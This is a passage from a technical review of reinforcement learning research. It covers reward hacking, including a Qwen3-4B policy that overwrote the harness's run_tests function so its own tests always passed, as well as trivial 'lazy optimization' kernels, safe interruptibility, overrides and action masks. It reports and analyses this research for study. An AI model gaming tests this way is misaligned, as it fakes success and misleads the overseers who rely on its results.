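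The policy still engaged in what is called lazy optimization, replacing one trivial operation with a kernel of its own and leaving the rest alone. AutoTriton shows the same pattern. On the second set of tasks, 30.6 percent of its programs were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2 percent were at least 1.2 times as fast.

Liu and colleagues considered whether the policy made trivial changes because training was unstable or because those changes earned reward. Stabilising training smoothed the learning curve but did not raise the share of clearly faster kernels. They then added a reward for the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels and discarded most samples in which that fraction was small, and the share rose. This is good evidence that the policy made trivial changes because they were rewarded, since changing what was rewarded was enough to change its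 behaviour.

### An exploit that spread and one that did not

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding testbed in which the exploit starts out very rare. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solves medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. The harness checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests. If the model's program defines its own run_tests, that definition replaces the harness's version, so the model can write tests that always pass. The prompt mentions the function but not that the model can overwrite it.

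In earlier runs with this loophole, the untrained model exploited it, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its responses. After 200 training steps, 79 percent of its responses on evaluation problems passed only the tests the model had written. In another 14 percent, the model solved the problem correctly and overwrote the function anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never did either.

Each training step used 256 responses, so even at a rate as low as 0.09 percent, an attempt at the exploit turns up about once every four steps. The exploit took hold after 80 to 100 steps. By then the policy would have produced about twenty attempts, even if training had not yet made them more frequent.

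The exploit earns no more than a correct honest solution, but it succeeds more reliably. In the version that Wong and colleagues use, passing the tests earns 3.0, and code that compiles earns 0.5 whether it is honest or not. When the exploit starts to spread, the policy is solving about 35 percent of the problems, so an honest attempt earns about 1.05 from the tests on average, while overwriting them earns close to 3.0.

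In the simplest case above, with one parameter for each kind of response, this exploit would have died out because correct answers vastly outnumbered it. It probably spread because the same few lines of code work on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution. Each success with the exploit then makes it more likely on all other problems too. On the hardest problems, it may also be the only success among 16 attempts, which gives it the same advantage of 3.9 as the lone copied kernel.

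*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes the opposite outcome in seven attempts to train a policy, by reinforcement learning, to exploit a flawed reward in Wordle, a game of guessing a secret word. The attempts started from a half-billion-parameter model that had learned from a scripted player and solved about 58 percent of its games. The rewards gave credit for coloured tiles, which mark correct letters, so a player could keep collecting credit by avoiding the solution and prolonging the game.

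When the reward was the average number of points per turn, the degenerate strategy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than normal play. Training made the policy better at Wordle instead. One run reached a 68 percent solve rate even though its reward valued misplaced letters above correctly placed ones, because good players also collect points for misplaced letters.

The author then based the reward on total points over the game, so every extra turn added to it. With the most exploitable scoring, a player that farmed tiles could get 3.2 to 3.4, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. The starting model's longer games already tended to have higher rewards, so training had examples to learn from. Partway through this run, the average game reached the maximum of six turns and the reward rose with it, but by the end the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns. The seventh run removed the penalty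 for drifting from the starting model, and exploitation still did not take over.

The model was capable of the exploit. When the author trained it to imitate a scripted tile collector, its score per turn rose from about 0.39 to 0.52 and its solve rate fell to 12.5 percent. The model did not keep this strategy under reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is the difference in how much extra reward each strategy gave. The coding exploit gave almost three times as much reward as an honest attempt, while collecting tiles gave about 1.6 times as much as solving quickly, even under the most favourable scoring. Collecting tiles also takes some skill over several turns, whereas the coding exploit is a few lines that always work.

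However, the Wordle result is weak evidence that exploitation cannot emerge under such a reward. Each setting had a single run, and the runs covered about 100 groups of games, compared with 3,200 groups of responses in the coding testbed. The author also judged the final policies by points per turn, even when training had rewarded total points. In the seventh run, the solve rate stayed the same while a measure that favours quick solutions fell, so some mild stalling may have been missed.

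### Reach, advantage and honest success

These experiments suggest that a policy settles on an exploit when small changes to the policy are enough to reach it, when the exploit earns much more reward than a real attempt at the task, and when real attempts rarely succeed.

How quickly a policy learns to hack depends on more than how often it hacked before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and recorded the step at which half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach that point than policies that hacked less. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing, which also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

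More attempts per problem made hacking start earlier, as one would expect if a rare exploit has to turn up before training can reinforce it. When the exploit appears in 0.09 percent of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it 1.4 percent of the time and a group of 64 contains it 5.6 percent of the time. A lone success also receives a larger advantage in the group of 64, about 7.9 instead of 3.9.

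Training reaches an exploit more easily if the exploit tends to accompany good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that are each biased towards some irrelevant feature of a response. Hacking began as early as step 68 with one bias and as late as step 478 with another. It began later when the favoured feature rarely accompanied real success on the task early in training. This fits the leakage term of Moya and colleagues, because when the feature does accompany success, rewarding good responses also reinforces the feature.

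The exploit's advantage often depends directly on how rarely honest attempts succeed. In the coding testbed, an exploit that always works earns $3(1-h)$ more on average than an honest attempt, where $h$ is the share of problems that the policy can solve. This advantage is 1.95 when $h$ is 35 percent and would be 0.3 at 90 percent. Honest success was near zero for the small kernel-writing model, but an exploit can also win at higher success rates if honest attempts fail often enough for the exploit's reliability to matter.

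If so, including easier problems should reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that it did. But easy problems alone aren't enough for learning. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy kernels, its reward soon stopped rising.

The order of the problems also matters. Deng and colleagues found that going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. This may be because the hard problems then come one after another, with few honest successes to compete with the exploit. When they simulated different orders in advance and chose a favourable one, they could train 96.6 percent longer on the same problems before hacking became dominant. The new order gave the model more time to learn honestly, but the loophole remained and earned the same reward.

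## Forced actions and who gets the credit

In the kernel and coding experiments, the policies produced the shortcuts themselves. When a harness overrides a policy, the reward comes from an action the policy did not choose, and the training algorithm has to credit that reward to something. What it credits affects whether the policy learns to manage without the override.

Suppose a policy can propose a safe action, which pays 1, or an unsafe one, which would cost 10. The harness replaces every unsafe proposal with the safe action. Both proposals then earn 1, so the policy has no reason to prefer either. A policy that proposes each half the time earns 1 with the override, but without it earns

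$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5.$$

Every policy scores 1 here, so proposing the unsafe action earns no more than proposing the safe one and isn't a degenerate strategy. But for the same reason, training doesn't remove it, and it doesn't show up in the reward curve.

A charge of 0.1 per override restores only a weak preference for safe proposals, because unsafe ones now earn 0.9 instead of 1. For the policy that proposes each action half the time, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, compared with +5.5 and −5.5 if the harness carried out unsafe proposals. If the rest of the episode makes returns vary by several points, a difference of 0.1 is hard to detect. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, helps only when little else varies. If the charge is the only difference between attempts in a group, the advantages are the same as they would be with the full loss of 10.

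### A decision process with substitutions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model of this situation, the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. It consists of an ordinary decision process plus one function,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the harness executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. If the harness changes nothing, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is simply $\pi(a \mid s)$. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy.

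A constraint is one example. If $C(s)$ is the set of actions allowed in state $s$, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \in C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose a policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.5 and two allowed actions 0.3 and 0.2. The harness then executes the allowed ones with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the policy puts all its probability on forbidden actions, $Z$ is zero and the harness needs some other rule.

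A harness can also let the policy propose an action and then replace it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes two common ways to choose the replacement. One is to draw a random action from those that pass a safety check, and the other is to hand control to a failsafe controller. In the example above, the replacement is always the safe action, so $P_A(\text{safe} \mid \pi, s) = 1$ for every policy.

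A random disturbance fits the model too. If the harness ignores the policy 90 percent of the time and draws an action from a fixed distribution $u$ instead, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = 0.1\,\pi(a \mid s) + 0.9\,u(a).$$

The function takes the whole policy as input, not just the proposed action, so the model also covers changes such as compressing a trained policy to fit on cheaper hardware, where lost precision may alter the policy's actions.

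### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt examine four objectives that learning algorithms pursue. All four lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they can lead to different policies when the harness replaces the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

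Evolution strategies work this way. They try many slightly different policies and move towards those with higher returns, without examining individual actions. The return includes any effect of the harness, so training fully accounts for substitutions. In the credit example, every policy returns 1, so training doesn't favour any of them.

Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, requires action values that satisfy

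$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for executing $a$, and the maximum assumes that the harness will carry out the best next action. Because $P_A$ doesn't appear in the equation, the equation's solution is the optimal policy for the process without substitutions, even though all the training data come from the process with them. In the credit example, the unsafe action has a value of −10, so the policy prefers the safe one.

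The other two objectives come from Sarsa, which uses the value of the next action instead of a maximum. With substitutions, "the next action" has two meanings. The virtual policy value draws $a'$ from the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

This equation doesn't contain $P_A$ either. A policy that always picks the action with the highest value under this equation is again optimal for the process without substitutions, so it doesn't take the substitutions into account.

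The empirical policy value uses the action that the harness executes:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\pi, s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$, not of proposing it. It reflects the substitutions that may follow $a$, but not the chance that the harness will replace $a$ itself. The learned policy therefore chooses each action as if the harness were certain to carry it out.

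| Objective | Algorithm | Allows for a substitution now | Allows for later substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

Sometimes no policy satisfies the empirical objective. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions. The first is worth 2, the second is worth −2, and the third pays 1 and returns to the same state. If the policy chooses the third action with certainty, however, the harness executes the second instead. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, the third action is worth more than 2, so the policy should always choose it. Once it always does, the harness substitutes the second action, the value of the third falls to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and the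 first becomes better, so no choice is stable.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) restate the model as a causal diagram and observe that, while substitutions remain in force, a policy that ignores how they might override its decisions will generally earn less than it could. They also correct the earlier diagram, which seemed to let the policy see the result of a substitution before choosing. In their version, the policy can adapt only to the general rule by which substitutions occur.

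### The robot and the rain

Designers may want a policy that ignores substitutions, despite that drawback. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the main forerunner of the model, aims for such a policy. In its example, a robot can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of going outside and carrying boxes in, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so a robot that takes the interruptions into account will stay indoors.

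Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than as part of the task. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, $\theta$ a cap on how often the interruption really happens, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that the robot must follow when it does. The executed actions then follow

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

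which is a special case of $P_A$. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, in the long run, the policy it learns acts as well as if no interruption would ever happen again.

They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it if the update draws the next action from the uninterrupted policy instead of the action the robot took. They call this version Safe Sarsa, and the same change gives Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any substitution rule that fits their function.

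This property would be just as useful for an override that designers plan to remove. A policy that has learned to act as if its choices always take effect should need no further training after the override is removed.

### The condition behind the guarantee

Q-learning can learn such a policy if, at each step, it observes the executed action and updates that action's value. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates then converge, with probability one, to the optimal action values of the process without substitutions. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as one divided by the number of visits. It also requires every action to be executed infinitely often in every state.

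A permanent override violates this last condition. In the credit example, the harness never executes the unsafe action, so the algorithm never updates its estimate of that action's value. If that estimate starts at 0, the safe action's estimate rises to 1 and the policy settles on the safe action. But if both estimates start at 5, as they might when designers use optimistic values to encourage exploration, the safe action's estimate falls to 1 while the unsafe action's stays at 5. The policy then proposes the unsafe action forever, and its training reward stays at 1.

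Ordinary exploration doesn't solve this, because picking a random action now and then varies only what the policy proposes, and the harness still determines which action runs. Langlois and Everitt note that for this reason no general rule for choosing actions guarantees enough exploration.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruptions themselves imperfect. The cap $\theta$ starts below 1 and approaches 1 slowly. In one of their schedules, on the $n$-th visit to a state, the policy explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the harness lets its choice through with probability at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $m$ actions to choose from, any particular action then has a chance of at least

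$$\frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{mn}$$

of being explored and executed. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so in the long run each action happens infinitely often, while interruptions become almost certain.

This guarantee takes effect very slowly. With four actions, a million visits to a state guarantee only about 3.6 expected executions of a given action. In the credit example, each execution would also bring a penalty of 10. Q-learning can become independent of the override only if the override sometimes allows an unsafe action. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not with a robot arm working beside people.

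The theorem for Virtual Sarsa has the same condition and also requires exploration to fade out eventually. Empirical Sarsa needs both conditions, and converges only if its objective has a solution.

### Whisky and gold

The whisky and gold environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows the opposite problem, in which designers want the policy to take substitutions into account. An agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 and loses 1 for every step. A flask of whisky worth 5 stands in its way. Drinking it raises the agent's rate of random exploration to 90 percent, so random actions replace most of the moves its policy would have chosen.

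According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), walking around the whisky takes six steps and earns 44, while the direct path earns about 1 and typically fails. The direct path takes only four steps, so an agent that could still control its moves after drinking would earn $50 + 5 - 4 = 51$. An algorithm that ignores action substitutions compares 51 with 44 and chooses the path through the whisky.

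Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, four squares by two. Random moves do less harm there, so they biased the moves away from the gold. After the agent drinks, the harness replaces its action 90 percent of the time. The replacement is down or left 40 percent of the time each, and up or right 10 percent each. An agent that always tries to go right, towards the gold, then moves right only 19 percent of the time ($0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1$) and left 36 percent of the time.

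In 15 training runs each, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it, as the four objectives predict. Empirical Sarsa has to account only for later substitutions, which is enough to avoid the whisky because every substitution in this game happens after the agent drinks. The algorithms split into the same pairs in the paper's tests with a supervisor, where one pair took the supervisor's interventions into account and the other did not.

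Recent language models do well in the game without any training on it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version with a map and a list of moves but no description of the goal. The models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9. The top score is higher than the 44 for walking around the whisky, so that model probably drank in some episodes and still reached the gold quickly. The scores therefore don't establish that the models took the random moves into account.

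### Three ways to record a forced step

Whether an algorithm accounts for a substituted action depends partly on what the harness records. After a forced step, the harness can credit the reward to the action the agent proposed, credit it to the action actually executed, or discard the step.

| What the harness records | Entry after an unsafe proposal in the credit example | What the policy learns |
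|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Unsafe action earned 1 | No preference |
| The proposal, with a charge of 0.1 | Unsafe action earned 0.9 | To propose the safe action |
| The executed action | Safe action earned 1 | The value of the safe action, but nothing about the unsafe one |
| Nothing | None | The value of the safe action, from fewer steps |

*Crediting the proposal* makes the override part of the environment. The policy learns what happens when it proposes an action that the harness may replace, and what it learns is accurate as long as the override stays in place. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky in the whisky game if the algorithm observed the agent's choices before the random replacement. This works only when the substitution in a state depends on nothing but the policy's choice in that state.

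Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, in a grid where an interruption could hold the agent in place. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as theory predicts for Q-learning, but only after the team changed the code so that updates used the executed action instead of the proposed one.

Penalizing overrides discourages the agent from proposing actions that will be overridden, while still crediting the result to the action it proposed. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) use a severe penalty in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. In their grid, stepping into lava gives a reward of −200. When the agent tries to do so, a human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a human intervened, and becomes less likely to try the move again.

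In the credit example, a penalty of 11 would have a similar effect. An unsafe proposal would then earn $1 - 11 = -10$, the same as it would earn without the override. The policy could learn the true difference between the two actions without carrying out the unsafe one. But to set the penalty, the designers must know how much harm the override prevents, and they often have only a rough idea.

A small penalty for triggering the override is enough if the policy can easily propose a safe action, but it may fail if the replacement action is better than anything the policy can do alone. Suppose the policy's own safe attempts earn 0.8 on average and the replacement earns 1. With a penalty of 0.1, triggering the override still earns 0.9, so training favours it. The penalty has to exceed 0.2 before the policy gains from making its own attempts. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each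 intervention improved training in their control tasks.

Unreadable output nearly vanished in Chen and colleagues' Sokoban runs but often spread in their FrozenLake runs. A penalty may also help to explain this difference. In FrozenLake, the harness made a random move when it couldn't read the output, credited the text with whatever that move earned, and applied no penalty.

*Crediting the executed action* suits Q-learning because it accurately records that the harness executed the safe action and that this action earned a reward of 1. However, the algorithm learns nothing about actions the harness never executes, which is why its convergence theorem requires every action to be tried infinitely often in every state.

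With a policy-gradient method, this way of recording can distort the update itself. These methods assume that the policy chose the recorded actions. Under that assumption, subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward makes no difference on average, because

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

When the harness picks the actions, their frequencies follow $P_A$ instead of $\pi$, and the sum need not be zero. In the credit example, every recorded action is the safe one, so the update is proportional to

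$$(1 - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{safe} \mid s).$$

With a baseline of 0, training makes the safe action more likely. With a baseline of 1, the true average reward, training changes nothing. If a critic overestimates the average at 1.2, training makes the safe action less likely. The baseline thus affects what the policy learns, although it should have no influence. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise recording the replacement only with off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

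Crediting the executed action is harder in practice with language models, because they output text and a move the harness makes has no text. Designers would have to write a response that leads to that move and train the model on it as if the model had produced it.

*Discarding the step* seems neutral, and sometimes it is. The warehouse robot doesn't cause the rain. If its designers drop every trip that rain interrupts, the remaining trips give the right value, 1, for going outside. The result is quite different when interruptions are a response to danger. Suppose a driving policy can take a short cut that is clear half the time and then pays 2, but otherwise leads to an accident costing 10. A human takes over exactly when an accident is about to happen. Without the human, the short cut is worth

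$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.$$

After the designers discard the interrupted trips, only clear ones remain in the records, so the short cut appears to be worth 2 and the policy will prefer it to a safe route worth 1. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

A common explanation for these differences is the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can follow one policy while learning the value of another, usually the best one. Leike and colleagues use this distinction to explain the whisky game. Q-learning evaluates the best policy as if the agent could follow it, and the best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold.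 Sarsa takes the agent's stumbling into account, so it learns that drinking leads to poor results. In their experiment, Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with its usual Q-learning update and avoided it when trained with a Sarsa update.

Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in that it evaluates its own current policy, yet it drinks the whisky, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they pursue different objectives and can end up with different policies.

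One could reply that Virtual Sarsa isn't on-policy, because it evaluates something other than the empirical policy, which is the behaviour that takes place. Under this narrower definition, the on-policy/off-policy distinction predicts which algorithms drink. But it doesn't separate Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies, even though the two treat a substitution at the present step differently. It also doesn't explain why Q-learning would stop drinking if the harness recorded proposals instead of executed actions, since the update rule would be the same.

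Another result from Leike and colleagues supports this. Rainbow normally uses several steps of real rewards in each update before adding its own estimate of later rewards. They switched this feature off for their tests because, with three steps, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. Three steps of real rewards reflect some of the effects of the random stumbling after the drink, which lowers the estimated value of drinking. They describe this as partly on-policy behaviour. Knowing which actions enter the update, at the present step and at later ones, is more informative than classifying the whole algorithm as on-policy or off-policy.

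This question is less settled for policy-gradient methods, which train most language-model agents. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE, the simplest such method, to later work, but they tested it on a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the harness favoured the actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst action the highest probability and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54, so it matched neither the evolution strategy, which took the substitution into account, nor the other algorithms, which ignored it.

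## Default actions, masks and shields

When a harness substitutes its own actions for a policy's, training gives the policy little incentive to learn what the harness already handles. For example, the policy can succeed without writing readable moves if the harness supplies a move after unreadable output, or without avoiding collisions if the harness blocks them. How much this matters depends largely on whether the harness will still substitute actions after training.

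### Default actions

A default action is what the harness does when it can't use the policy's output. It might skip the turn, make a random move or follow a simple script. The policy then doesn't have to learn the answer format. If the default is always a legal move, the policy also has less need to learn which moves are legal.

The incentive to produce unreadable output depends on how good the default action is. In a game with four possible moves, for example, the one good move gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The table shows how often the policy must choose the good move itself for readable output to earn more reward than unreadable output.

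| Default after unreadable output | Average reward of the default | Accuracy needed | Accuracy needed with a charge of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 0 | Above 0% | Any |
| Random move | 0.25 | Above 25% | Above 15% |
| Random legal move, when two moves are legal | 0.50 | Above 50% | Above 40% |
| Script that is right 80% of the time | 0.80 | Above 80% | Above 70% |

A policy gains from a random default move only if it plays worse than chance, as a language model might if it names the same direction on every map. A random legal move is harder to beat because the harness has already ruled out two of the bad moves. A policy using the wrapper that Kunz and colleagues wrote for their network simulator could propose only invalid attacks and still do as well as an attacker that picks valid ones at random.

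In the FrozenLake runs of Chen and colleagues, language models drifted towards output that triggers a default action. The researchers had added the unreadable labels on purpose, so the runs show that training can reinforce such output, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The calculation above is the only evidence for the same drift when the default is better, such as a competent script.

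Designers can penalize unusable output, as Chen and colleagues did in Sokoban. They can also end the episode without reward or discard the step from training. Discarding the step removes the reward for unreadable output, but also most of the pressure to stop producing it. Suppose the algorithm learns only from the readable steps and uses their average return as its baseline. The advantages of those steps then sum to zero. Updates from good moves lower the probability of unreadable output, but updates from bad moves raise it by the same total amount, so on average it doesn't change.

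### Masks

A mask prevents invalid actions instead of repairing them. Game-playing agents often need one because a single list has to cover every action that could ever be valid. For the strategy game Dota 2, this list has 1,837,080 entries (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). In games with such large lists, an action picked at random is usually invalid. With a mask, the policy doesn't need to learn which actions are valid in each situation.

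The policy network produces a number, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The mask replaces the logit of every invalid action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, which makes its probability practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón explain the effect on training with a four-action example. All four logits start at 1, the policy picks action 1, and it receives a reward of 1. The table gives the direction of the resulting update for each logit, first without a mask and then with action 3 masked.

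| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Update with a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, rewarding action 1 lowers the logits of all the other actions, including action 3, but with the mask, the logit of action 3 doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so the mask doesn't distort training. However, the policy never learns that action 3 is invalid. In a large network its logit may still drift because the actions share parameters, but no update directly lowers it.

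### Removing a mask

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens without the mask in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time a worker collected a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. Each action had to name the square of the unit to carry it out, and usually only two squares held a unit that could take orders. A random choice of square was therefore valid 12.5 percent of the time on a 4×4 map, but only about 0.35 percent on a 24×24 map.

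Huang and Ontañón compared an action mask with penalties of different sizes for each invalid action. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target, but not the remaining details of an order. They trained for 500,000 steps and averaged the returns over four runs per setting.

| Map | Mask kept on | Mask removed after training | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 0 | 40 |
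| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the mask, agents solved the task on every map and found their first reward within about 400 steps. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents kept some of their skill. On the largest map they aimed about 150 actions per game at squares without a usable unit, wasting at least three quarters of their turns. They could still collect resources because a wasted turn only used up time.

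A rough calculation suggests why the loss is greater on larger maps. Suppose training has raised the right square's logit 5 above every other square's, and ignore the second usable unit. The right square then has weight $e^5 \approx 148$, against 1 for each other square. The policy picks the right square about 91 percent of the time on the 4×4 map, which has 15 other squares, but only about 21 percent of the time on the 24×24 map, which has 575. With the mask on, the policy makes the right choice on both maps, so there is no training signal to widen the gap between the logits.

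The penalty of 1 failed in a different way. On the three smaller maps, the agents almost stopped choosing invalid units, but they also collected almost nothing. On the largest map, they still made about 50 invalid choices per game. Early in training, an agent on the 4×4 map picks an invalid square in about 175 of 200 steps and so loses about 175 points, while each collected resource earns only 1. It can avoid this loss by giving harmless orders to its own units. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the large penalty discouraged exploration.

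Doing nothing is then a degenerate strategy by the definition used so far, because it earns more than the agent's clumsy attempts at the task. It is also a trap, because an agent that gave only valid orders and collected resources would earn 40.

A penalty of 0.01 for invalid actions worked on the smallest map, where agents trained with it outperformed agents whose mask had been removed, but it failed on all the other maps. With no penalty and no mask, agents on the largest map wasted about 198 of their 200 turns. In this game, penalizing invalid actions could replace the mask only when valid actions were easy to find by chance.

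Huang and Ontañón also tried a careless form of masking, in which the agent sampled from the masked probabilities but was updated as if the unmasked policy had chosen the actions. This is the same error as crediting a policy with the harness's choices. On the smallest map, these agents scored 59.6 because they learned to cross it and harvest a second set of resources. On the largest, they scored 38.5. But their policies changed far more from one update to the next than those of the other agents, and training on the largest map took almost three times as long as with proper masking.

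### Why agents learn slowly without a mask

An agent without a mask that keeps trying invalid actions should eventually learn to avoid them. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found that it also learns to avoid these actions in states where they are valid.

In their example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". This action does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters in both places, the probability of "descend" also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

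In their simplified model, each state $s$ has a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the logit of action $a$ is

$$z_a(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w_a,$$

where $w_a$ is a list of adjustable weights. An update that discourages $a$ in the corridor subtracts a small multiple of $\phi(s)$ from $w_a$. At the staircase $s^*$, the logit then falls by the same multiple of $\phi(s^*) \cdot \phi(s)$. Suppose the features are scaled so that $\phi(s) \cdot \phi(s) = 1$ everywhere, and the product for the corridor and the staircase is 0.8. Each time the logit falls by 5 in the corridor, it falls by 4 at the staircase. With 43 actions that start out equally likely, this alone cuts the probability of "descend" at the staircase from 2.3 percent to about 0.04 percent.

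Zabounidis and colleagues prove a general version. Let $n$ be the number of actions and $K$ the total amount by which training has pushed down the logit at the staircase. Until the agent first gets there,

$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that invalid actions are always worse than the best valid one. Many algorithms include a bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps the probability above a floor but doesn't stop it from falling.

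The effect appeared in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. In training without a mask, the probability of "descend" at staircases dropped from 2.3 percent to below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50 and 100 percent.

Training without a mask mainly slowed learning. Once agents reached staircases often enough, they relearned the action, and their final return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for agents with a mask. In a simpler version of the game, the same type of agent did slightly better without a mask (19.2) than with one (18.9).

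But the agents with the best start depended on the true masks, and without them their return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Even in a simple corridor task where nearly all agents came close to the maximum return of 1, agents trained with a mask fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 without it. Zabounidis and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal features were in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't. With a mask, the correlation stayed between 0.8 and 1. The mask already determined which actions were valid, so the network had not learned to tell a staircase from a corridor for that purpose.

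The loss is much larger than in the harvesting game. One likely reason is that the mask in Craftax also blocked dangerous actions, such as stepping into lava. Removing the mask exposed the agents to harm, whereas in µRTS it only slowed them down.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose keeping the mask during training and having the network learn to predict it. They add a small output for each action that estimates whether the action is valid, and train these outputs on the true masks. After training, the predictions replace the masks. Agents with predicted masks reached 43.2, almost the same as agents trained without any mask.

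The method worked well only when training gave more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour. A version without this weighting reached 21.2. The method also requires true masks during training, so it suits cases where a simulator can supply information that a real machine lacks.

### Shields

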